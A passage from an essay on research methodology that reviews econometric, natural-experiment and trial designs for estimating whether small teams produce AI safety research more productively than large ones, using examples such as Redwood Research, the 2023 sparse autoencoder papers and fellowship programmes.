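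All these studies measure team size by counting a paper's authors, including any who helped for only an afternoon. They don't account for the size of the organisation around the authors, so they can't help a researcher choose between a three-person non-profit and a three-person group at OpenAI.

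## Comparisons that hold the people or the problem fixed

Author fixed effects don't adjust for the ability of a researcher's colleagues. But if enough people have worked in several overlapping teams, an analyst can adjust for it by estimating everyone's contribution jointly.

### Estimating each person's contribution

The simplest model adds up the members' abilities and multiplies the total by a factor for the size of the team:

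output = λₙ × (sum of the members' abilities) + luck

Here a person's ability is their average output when working alone, so λ₁ is 1. If λ₂ were also 1, two people would produce as much together as they would separately. A lower λ₂ would mean that each person gets less done in a pair.

In this made-up example, three people work in four teams, each for the same length of time, and luck plays no part:

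| Team | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mia alone | 6 | Mia's ability is 6 |
| Noor alone | 4 | Noor's ability is 4 |
| Mia and Noor | 8 | Separately they would produce 10, so λ₂ = 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Mia and Tom | 12 | Their abilities add up to 12/0.8 = 15, so Tom's is 9 |

Everyone gets 20% less done in a pair than they would alone. Output per person still averages 5 both for people working alone and for people in pairs, because Tom, the ablest of the three, never works alone and raises the pairs' average enough to offset the loss.

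The answer depends heavily on the one project that Mia and Noor did together. Without it, nobody could separate Tom's ability from the effect of working in a pair. If bad luck had cut that project's output from 8 to 7, the estimated loss would be 30% instead of 20%, and Tom's estimated ability would rise from 9 to about 11. This is why real studies need many projects per person.

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, applied the method to 41,049 economics articles from 1995 to 1999, using journal quality as the measure of output. The estimates were 0.67 for λ₂ and 0.48 for λ₃, so two authors of equal ability produced an article 34% better than either would have written alone (2 × 0.67 = 1.34), and three produced one 44% better (3 × 0.48 = 1.44).

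The unadjusted gaps were much wider. The average two-author article scored 60% higher than the average solo article, and the average three-author article scored 70% higher. Much of the larger teams' apparent advantage arose because more capable economists tended to write together. People who doubt the claims for small safety teams usually suspect the opposite selection effect, in which the most capable researchers choose the smallest groups.

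Output per author was a third lower in pairs than in solo work, and about half the solo level in groups of three. But if each member of a pair spent only half as long on the article as a solo author would, the pair produced 34% more than a solo author in the same total hours. The data include neither hours nor start dates, so they can't show whether pairs produced more per hour or how long any article took.

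The effect of a second author also depends on who it is. Bonhomme sorted the authors into four types. Solo articles by the top type averaged 14.9 on the scale of journal quality, and articles by two top authors averaged 23.3. Articles by a top author and a partner of any other type averaged 11.3 or less, below the top type's solo average.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found a similar pattern in 2019 across 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. They gave each person a score for how many citations their work tends to attract, then examined how teammates' scores combine. Teams generally did better than people working alone, but the advantage shrank as the gap between the members' scores grew. A team's result typically depended on something close to the harmonic mean of the scores, which leans towards the lowest one. For scores of 10 and 40, the harmonic mean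 is

2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/40) = 16

while the ordinary average is 25. A pair with scores of 10 and 40 would therefore do only about as well as two people who both score 16. If safety research works in the same way, a weak hire costs a team more than its average ability suggests, and careful hiring could explain more of a small team's success than the earlier example of 100 candidates implied.

These methods hold the members' usual performance fixed, but not the promise of each project. Bonhomme has to assume that when people form teams, they don't know in advance how well a particular project will go. If a researcher saves her best idea for a team of three, that assumption fails, and the estimated effect of the small team then includes the quality of her idea. The sample includes only economists with at least five articles in the period, about a tenth of those in the original data. No article has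 more than three authors, so the results can't be used to predict what happens when a group grows from four people to forty.

### How researchers choose projects and partners

A model can also include how people choose projects and partners. *Team Stability* (Badev, 2026) does this for 449 economists at the Federal Reserve Board, who wrote 1,918 papers between 2007 and 2019. In the model, economists join the projects that are worth most to them. A team is stable only if every member would rather stay than leave or start a project alone.

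The results show that the choice of team is far from random. Other things being equal, the value that members get from a team falls as it grows, from −0.12 for two people to about −1.8 for five on the model's scale. But one teammate from the same section of the Board adds about 2.3, and a past collaborator adds about 2.4, so familiarity can outweigh the disadvantages of size. Comparing the Board's large and small teams could therefore partly mean comparing people who know each other well with people who don't.

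Workload is another possible confounder. Badev estimates the economists' policy work each year from how hard the staff's remarks at interest-rate meetings are to read, assuming that denser briefings take more work. In the model, going from a quiet year to a busy one cuts solo projects by 24% and raises participation in team projects by 22%. Busy economists also have less time for research, so someone who ignored workload could blame teams for delays caused by their members' other duties.

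The evidence for this shift towards teams is weaker than it looks from the percentages. It comes from only thirteen years, and in the unadjusted figures busy years had a smaller share of team projects. Busy years show a larger share only after the model adjusts for who worked at the Board and whom they already knew.

The study also counts only the Board's own economists as team members. Of the papers with one Board author, 71% had co-authors elsewhere, so most of the "solo" projects were collaborations. The study doesn't measure the papers' quality or how many months they took. In its model, a team's value is whatever makes people want to be in it, which could be enjoyable company as easily as fast research.

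The model fit some large teams of new economists poorly, and Badev suspects that the institution had assigned people to these teams. Assigned teams could help measure the effect of size, because their members didn't choose each other. But managers may have given the larger teams harder problems or less experienced people.

### The same discovery made twice

Sometimes two teams independently make the same discovery at about the same time, which lets researchers hold the problem fixed. *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) introduced an automated way to find such cases. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that the method searches for papers that other researchers frequently cite together in the same brackets. The search produced 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical papers. The two papers in a pair tend to have similar wording, and journals often printed them back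 to back.

Bikard compares the method to research on human twins. Twins have essentially the same genes, so differences between them reveal the influence of their surroundings. Similarly, differences in what happens to two versions of one discovery can reveal the influence of the surroundings in which each was made. For example, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* to study how location affects the use of research. They found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries from outside the main centres of commercial research in their field.

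The method can also reveal some failures. In London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?*, Bikard points out that nobody normally observes a missed opportunity. If a company develops one team's discovery but nobody develops the other team's version, researchers can study the second version as a missed opportunity.

Comparing twin papers works less well for speed, because it includes only cases where both teams finished, and at about the same time. Suppose a small team and a large team start on the same problem on the same day. The small team is equally likely to need 6, 8, 10 or 12 months, and the large team 10, 12, 14 or 16, so the small team is four months faster on average. If papers count as twins only when they come out within two months of each other, six of the sixteen possible combinations qualify. In those six, the small team took 10.7 months on average and the large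 team 11.3, so the lead shrinks from four months to about three weeks. The comparison leaves out the other ten combinations, in which the small team finished at least four months earlier. In practice, the slower team might have given up or turned its work into a different paper.

Start dates would make such pairs more informative. If two teams publish in the same month, the one that started later was faster.

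### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Two well-known AI safety papers, one by a small team and one by a large company, appeared at almost the same time. Both concern the artificial neurons inside language models, which are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the neurons' activity into a larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

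On 15 September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors posted a paper that applied the method to language models. They used free public models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, small enough to study on a single GPU. On 4 October, 19 days later, Anthropic published a paper by Trenton Bricken and 24 co-authors. They trained their own one-layer language model and used 8 billion samples of its neurons' activity to train autoencoders with up to about 131,000 features. Both papers reported that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons.

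Soon after these two papers, other researchers used the same kind of tool on far larger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in its study of emergent misalignment. But the pair is still a tempting example for supporters of small teams, because five people with modest resources published before 25 people at a rich company.

The comparison is less clear if we count from when each project began. One of Cunningham's co-authors, Lee Sharkey, had already tested the method on artificial data with two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, and posted the results in December 2022. Counted from then, the small team's result took at least nine months. Anthropic's researchers had discussed a similar approach in a September 2022 paper, but that doesn't show when they began working on it seriously. Without both start dates, we can't tell from the 19 days between the papers which team worked faster.

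The difference in team size is also uncertain. Anthropic's paper lists 25 authors but marks only five as core contributors, and the small team's paper has five authors in total. The other twenty Anthropic authors may have spent months on the project or only a few days. If most of them helped briefly, the comparison is closer to one between two groups of five, one of which had a large company's support.

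The two teams also produced somewhat different things. Anthropic's paper was much longer, with detailed tests of individual features and a tool for browsing them, and this work could easily account for 19 days. The teams weren't fully independent either, since members of the small team had posted early results online that summer, where anyone at Anthropic could read them.

Even a perfectly matched pair of teams would prove little, because the small team would publish first half the time by luck alone. If small teams actually published first in 60% of such pairs, a researcher would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test. The researcher would also have to choose the pairs without knowing which team published first, but people remember this pair partly because the small team did.

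### Redwood Research at different sizes

Following one organisation as it grows and shrinks holds its general purpose and some of its people fixed. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, is a useful case because its leaders discussed its growth openly.

In October 2021 Redwood Research answered questions on an online forum. It had ten staff and hoped to grow into a lab that did a lot of alignment research. Its leaders expected trouble finding suitable people, finding good enough projects, and keeping the organisation "functional and coordinated as it scales".

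In the two years to early 2023, Redwood had between 6 and 15 full-time research staff. It also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary research programme. About ten people left, some in layoffs, and Redwood had ten researchers at the end of that period.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that trying to scale up too quickly was Redwood's most important error so far. He thought it had led to other organisational mistakes and put stress on inexperienced managers. He also agreed with outside critics that Redwood was producing research too slowly, and expected that each person would get better management with fewer staff.

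Thomas's judgement carries some weight because he knew about Redwood's unpublished projects. But he was criticising how fast Redwood grew, not its size. New people need training and managers need time to learn, much as Brooks described, so a lab that took five years to reach fifteen researchers might have avoided the problem. Redwood's range of sizes is also too narrow to test the main claim, because it always had more than five researchers and its permanent research staff never came close to thirty.

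Several other things changed along with the number of staff:

- **Research agenda.** Redwood dropped its first main project, moved into interpretability, and by early 2023 was moving away from that too. Its best-known work, on control, came after it had shrunk.
- **Experience.** Its leaders had spent two years learning to run a research organisation, partly from their mistakes.
- **Staff.** The layoffs and departures changed who worked there, so the ten people of 2023 weren't the ten of 2021.
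- **Available models.** In 2021 Redwood answered a joke question on the forum with a few sentences from GPT-3. Later, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, could describe using the coding agent Claude Code to write software that edited four hours of video.

If Redwood did better research after it shrank, the reason could be its smaller size, better models or its new agenda. Comparing it with a similar group whose staff numbers stayed the same over those years would control for the improvement in models, as long as both groups had access to them. It wouldn't control for the new agenda, which may have suited Redwood better at any size.

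Thomas's explanation also suggests a confounder. He thought Redwood grew too fast partly because it hadn't worked out clearly enough what kind of research it wanted to produce. Unclear aims can slow a group of any size. If they also led Redwood to hire too many people, it would have both grown and produced research slowly even if the extra staff did no harm.

### When a team loses a member

Redwood's leaders decided when to hire and whom to keep, and those decisions depended on how the research was going. An unexpected death changes a team for reasons unrelated to its research, so researchers can compare the colleagues of someone who died with similar people whose colleagues lived.

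In a 2010 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tracked the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss seemed to depend more on whether a co-author had worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

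In a 2018 study, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used tax and patent records to follow American inventors who had lost a co-inventor to premature death. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down by about 15%. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The researchers concluded that people who work together repeatedly build up something valuable that they can't easily replace with a new partner. In Bonhomme's model, each person's ability stays the same whoever they work with, so the model leaves this out.

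These studies handle selection much better than a simple comparison of small and large teams does, but a death removes a particular person as well as reducing the headcount. Suppose three inventors produce six results a year between them. One dies, and the other two then produce 3.4 a year, so output per person falls from 2 to 1.7. The survivors have lost their colleague's knowledge and years of shared experience, so the 15% drop can't be attributed to team size alone. Two people who had always worked as a pair might still produce two results each.

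The findings could support either side of the argument about team size. If members of small teams get to know each other better, their shared experience is a mediator and should be counted as part of the effect of size. But three people inside a big lab can work together for just as long, and they may be less likely to split up when a grant runs out.

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable Future Fund could no longer pay the grants it had promised to AI safety groups. Redwood, for example, never received $6.6 million. The collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anybody's research, so one could study team size by comparing groups that lost FTX grants with groups that had similar grants from other funders. Nobody seems to have done this, and the results would be hard to interpret. Groups that lost the money may have had to cut computing as well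 as staff, and some of their researchers probably spent months looking for new funders.

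## Experiments and records that could settle the question

The surest way to separate the effect of team size from people's choices of team and problem is to assign people to teams at random and give every team a problem from the same list. Mao and colleagues ran an online experiment of this kind, but each team worked for only an hour. Nobody seems to have run one with safety researchers over weeks or months, although training programmes already have new fellows every few months, experienced mentors and a supply of problems, which is most of what it would take.

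### A trial with teams of two, four and eight

A trial could work like this:

1. Several programmes recruit fellows in the usual way. Before anyone knows their team, they all agree to work in a team of any size, and the organisers publish their plan for analysing the results.
2. The organisers draw lots to put each fellow in a team of two, four or eight.
3. Mentors write a common list of problems, and the organisers draw lots again to give each team one of them.
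4. Every team gets the same computing budget and 960 hours of work. Two people working full-time use up the hours in twelve weeks, four people in six weeks and eight people in three.
5. Each team hands in a report when it has a usable result or when its hours run out. Judges who don't know the size of the team score the report against a standard that the organisers fixed in advance.

Because every team has the same number of person-hours, the scores measure output per person-hour, while the dates measure speed. If teams of two and eight use all their hours and score equally well, they are equally productive per person-hour, but the teams of eight finish in a quarter of the time. A pair would have to reach a usable result in fewer than 240 person-hours to beat a team of eight that needed its full three weeks.

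Short projects exaggerate one disadvantage of larger teams. If everyone needs a week to learn the subject and each team has 24 person-weeks in total, a pair spends 2 of them learning and a team of eight spends 8. In a project that lasted a year, the difference would hardly matter. The organisers could give everyone a paid week of preparation before the hours start to count.

Programmes might object to any lottery. A commenter defending MATS, in the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 such programmes, argued against choosing fellows by lottery because human-level AI may be only a few years away and admitting even slightly weaker fellows could be harmful. A lottery that only assigned fellows to team sizes would avoid this problem, since the programme would still choose whom to admit. But it would disrupt how fellows work. According to MATS's *Do returning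 applicants do better than first-timers*, the programme places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so few mentors are used to leading eight people.

### Scoring different teams' work

Judges can score projects without knowing who did them. *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 310 student teams at a German university, in which 40 entrepreneurs and investors assessed business proposals of at most ten slides. Three of them scored each proposal separately, with the team's names and pictures removed. A safety trial would need a similar limit on length, because eight people can write a longer report than two. The organisers could also ask the judges to guess each team's size afterwards. If the judges were right much more often than the third of the time expected by chance, the reports were revealing team size.

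A computer can score solutions to some safety problems. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a way of training a model out of a fault such as deception or flattery. The researchers carried out every idea themselves, used it to train a small model three times, and measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score it closed. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

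The study mainly compared people with AI agents, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven faults that the people worked on. The comparison was uneven because the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the people couldn't revise theirs. The study didn't involve teams of different sizes, but it measured the work of 28 experienced researchers on a common scale, which a trial of team size would also need to do.

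On this scale, a method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of three to five tests. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. A trial would need easier problems or more forgiving scoring, because the judges couldn't tell good teams from bad ones if most teams scored zero.

Automatic scoring also works only for problems that somebody has already defined. It would have given Truthful AI no credit for discovering emergent misalignment. A trial that used only benchmarks would therefore leave out finding new problems, which small teams are supposed to do best, so human judges would have to score some of the problems.

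### Letting people choose, and letting teams talk

Participants' choices can bias a randomised experiment, as METR (2026) found. It paid 57 software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that it had probably underestimated how much AI speeds people up.

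In a trial of team size, people who dislike large teams might similarly refuse to join, or might leave once they learned their assignment. If only those who tolerate large teams stayed, the teams of eight would look better than they should. The organisers should therefore get everyone's agreement before the draw and count each fellow under the team size they drew, even if they leave. METR's ideas for better experiments include shorter, more intense studies, higher pay and tasks that the researchers choose.

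Letting teams choose can change results even when everyone cooperates. Boss and colleagues randomly decided whether students could choose their teammates, their business idea, both or neither. Compared with teams that chose neither, those that chose their idea scored 0.40 standard deviations higher, and those that chose their teammates scored 0.20 higher. Teams that chose both scored only 0.10 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the pairs in a safety trial chose their own problems while the teams of eight were assigned theirs, any advantage from choosing would look like an effect of team size.

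Assigning everything, including the problems, also has a drawback, because small teams may do better partly by finding good problems. The organisers could let half of the teams of each size choose their own problem. If small teams do better only in that half, the reason is probably how they choose. But the trial would need four times as many teams to compare the gap between small and large teams across the two halves as precisely as it measures the overall gap.

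Sharing ideas between teams also distorts the comparison. Suppose pairs would score 60 and teams of eight would score 40 without sharing. If a fifth of each team's result comes from teams of the other size, pairs score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, and teams of eight score 44. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many teams.

Such borrowing is likely because it helps. When Chen and colleagues stopped five AI agents from reading one another's results, the agents' score on one fault fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each condition was run only once. Boss and colleagues kept their students apart by putting them in different time slots and different wings of a building, and had someone watch the doors. They also never gave two teams in the same room the same idea.

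If a programme's fellows share an office, the organisers could assign one team size to each site. Barboni, Bohsali and Giannone (2026), in *Scaling Up, Splitting Apart*, did this with villages in rural India, where women learned to make soap in teams of 5, 8 or 12. But teams at one site have the same managers and facilities, so each additional team adds less information. With ten teams per site and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many teams as it would if their results were independent.

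### How many teams a trial needs

The number of teams depends on how much their output varies and how small a difference the trial has to detect. Since a few teams may produce many times as much as the rest, it makes sense to compare the logarithm of output. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, using the usual 5% test, the number of teams of each size is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²

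where s is the standard deviation of log output and d is the difference in log output between two team sizes. If s is 1, a team one standard deviation above the middle produces 2.7 times as much as a typical team. Detecting a doubling, for which d is ln 2 = 0.69, then takes 15.7 / 0.48, or about 33 teams of each size. Smaller differences take many more:

| Difference in output | Teams of each size | Fellows in all |
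|---|---|---|
| 100% more | 33 | 462 |
| 50% more | 96 | 1,344 |
| 25% more | 315 | 4,410 |

A cohort of 120 fellows would make eight teams of each size, so MATS would need just over four cohorts to supply enough teams for even the first row. The programmes could supply them together, since the audit of talent programmes cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The last row would require all the fellows in the field for about two years, which is nearly seven times as many people as the 645 full-time staff in the 2025 census.

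The standard deviation of 1 is a guess. If it were 0.5, a quarter as many teams would be enough, and a pilot with a few dozen teams could show which figure is closer. The organisers could also adjust for how able the fellows seemed when they applied. If application scores predicted a quarter of the variation in output, the 33 teams needed would fall to 25. Having each team run several short projects would also reduce the number needed, because luck would partly average out.

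Zero has no logarithm, so an analysis of log output would have to leave out teams that produce nothing, which would bring survivorship bias into the trial. The trial could instead compare the share of teams of each size that reach a usable result. Telling 60% from 40% takes about 97 teams of each size, but telling 60% from 55% takes more than 1,500. The real effect was that small in the example at the start, where selection accounted for 15 of the 20 points and team size for only 5.

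The soap experiment shows that even a large trial can settle little. It had 206 teams and 1,582 women, more than twice as many people as the safety census. Women in teams of 12 made an average of 0.96 bars each per hour of meetings, and those in teams of 5 made 0.51 bars more, or about 53%, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The larger teams still made more soap in total. A Covid wave interrupted the fieldwork, and many teams never made any soap, which probably added to the uncertainty.

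Barboni and colleagues also asked the women whom they talked to, and a trial of researchers could easily include the same question. The typical member had about two regular contacts whether her team had 5 people or 12, so the larger teams tended to split into smaller groups. If teams of eight researchers also split this way, the trial would partly be comparing one pair with four loosely connected pairs.

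AI agents are a cheaper way to get many teams. *rTaste* (2026) had single agents and teams of agents propose experiments. Out of every five proposals, teams made 0.71 more good ones than single agents did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 fewer to 1.52 more. The agents in each team were copies of the same model, so the result is weak evidence about people, who differ in ability and have to get along. But it could help a lab decide how many agents to assign to a problem.

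### Funding lotteries and cut-offs

Some funders already award grants by lottery, which makes it harder to dismiss randomisation in research as impractical. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to do so. The British Academy (2025) has extended the lottery for its smallest grants to 2028 so it can study longer-term results. Its fellows check that each application is good enough, and a draw then decides which approved applicants get money.

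In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the New Zealand funding lottery as an experiment and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so funding could have done anything from cutting their output by a third to raising it by 39%. HERC, an Oxford research centre involved in the work, called the result inconclusive but valuable as a proof of concept.

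These lotteries randomize who gets money but not team size. A funder could randomize size by drawing lots among approved three-person groups for grants to hire three more people. The groups that grew would have the same kind of founders and problems as those that didn't. Because the winners would also have more money, the funder might give the losers the same sum for computing and other costs. The comparison would then show whether extra people help more than the same money spent on other things. *Funding Team Science* suggests another experiment, in which some review panels consider a proposal's team size and others don't. This would test a rule for choosing projects, and would provide evidence about the effects of size only if the rule led the funder to support teams of different sizes.

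If a funder won't choose applicants by lottery, researchers can compare those who scored just above a cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a later difference probably comes from the funding. The audit of talent programmes recommends this method because the programmes already hold the scores, and anyone can look up who works in AI safety 18 months later. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Their cohorts are small (12 to 16 people at LASR Labs), so several programmes would have to pool their data.

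Not every admissions cut-off is useful for comparing people who just passed with people who just missed. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants to MATS scored well enough to reach the final stage, but those just above the line almost never made it onto a mentor's ranking, so passing it barely changed their chances. The decisions that mattered were made later, when each research group ranked its own applicants, and each of those cut-offs involved only a few people. People who just miss a cut-off can also reapply and get in, which makes the two groups more alike. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

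Following only some of the applicants can create a false result. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed an early grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one, and found that the near misses did 21% better afterwards. But the comparison covered only people who later applied again. Suppose half of each group are strong scientists whose papers get 20 citations, and the other half are weaker scientists whose papers get 10. If all the winners apply again but only the strong near misses do, the averages are 15 for the winners and 20 for the near misses, although missing the grant helped nobody. The study dropped the weakest winners to try to correct for this, but that may not be enough if near misses apply again only when they have done well.

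Even a perfect study of applicants just above and below a funding cut-off would measure the effect of funding rather than team size. If those who just missed did as well as those who just passed, that would suggest able people succeed without the grant, but the winners could be working alone or in a lab of fifty. The study would measure the effect of team size only if passing the cut-off changed the number of people on a project, for example if a funder paid for six researchers above a certain score and three below it.

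### A register of projects

A public register would cost far less than a trial. Funders would enter every project when they agree to pay for it, listing its start date, staff and aim. They would record the outcome on a fixed date, say 18 months after the start, whether or not the team had finished. If funders made registration a condition of the grant, teams that expected to fail couldn't stay out. Large labs would have to join too, or there would be few large teams to compare. A lab that wanted to keep its plans secret could report only how many projects of each size it had started, finished and dropped.

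The staff entry should cover fellows and outside collaborators, with the hours they worked. It should also give the team's size at the start, because successful teams hire and failing ones lose people. If a group of four makes a discovery and grows to twelve, the discovery will look like the work of a large team in a list that shows only current size. A note on why the team was that size would help show whether its computing budget or choice of problem resulted from its size.

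A fixed follow-up date prevents the error that comes from averaging only finished projects. In the earlier example, projects needed 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, and small teams ran out of money after 12. A register would show that half the teams of each size had finished by month 12, so neither size was faster. By month 18 the large teams would be ahead, 75% to 50%, and the register would show that the unfinished small teams had stopped for lack of money.

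A register can't remove sorting, because people would still choose their teams. It could reduce the problem by letting analysts track the same researchers from one team to another, as the citation studies do, but with start dates and failed projects included. The register would take several years to fill, although the Long-Term Future Fund has already made enough grants for a large study if it had recorded them all this way.

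### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each test would find if one explanation accounted for the whole of small teams' apparent lead in output per person:

| Explanation | Trial with assigned people and problems | Complete register | Funding cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size effect | Small teams do better | Small teams do better, even when the people and the newness of the problem are the same | No prediction |
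| Sorting by ability | No difference | Small teams do better, but the same people do equally well in large ones | Near misses do about as well as winners, if ability matters more than money |
| Missing failures | No difference | The lead disappears once every project counts | Success rates fall in both groups once researchers trace everyone |
| Chance extremes | Equal averages, with small teams at both the top and the bottom | Equal averages, and this year's leaders fall back next year | No prediction |
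| Easy problems | No difference | Small teams do better overall, but not on equally new problems | No prediction |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, so how much the lead shrinks from one kind of evidence to the next matters more than whether it disappears. If small teams led by 60% in published work, by 30% in a complete register and by 10% in a trial, missing failures would account for about half of the apparent lead. Most of the rest would come from sorting and the choice of problems.

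If a trial with 33 teams of each size found no difference, the 95% interval would run from small teams producing 38% less than large ones to 62% more, under the same assumptions as before. That would rule out small teams being twice as productive, but not 25% more productive, which would still matter to a funder. The result would also apply only to teams of up to eight people, so a lab of forty would need a separate trial.
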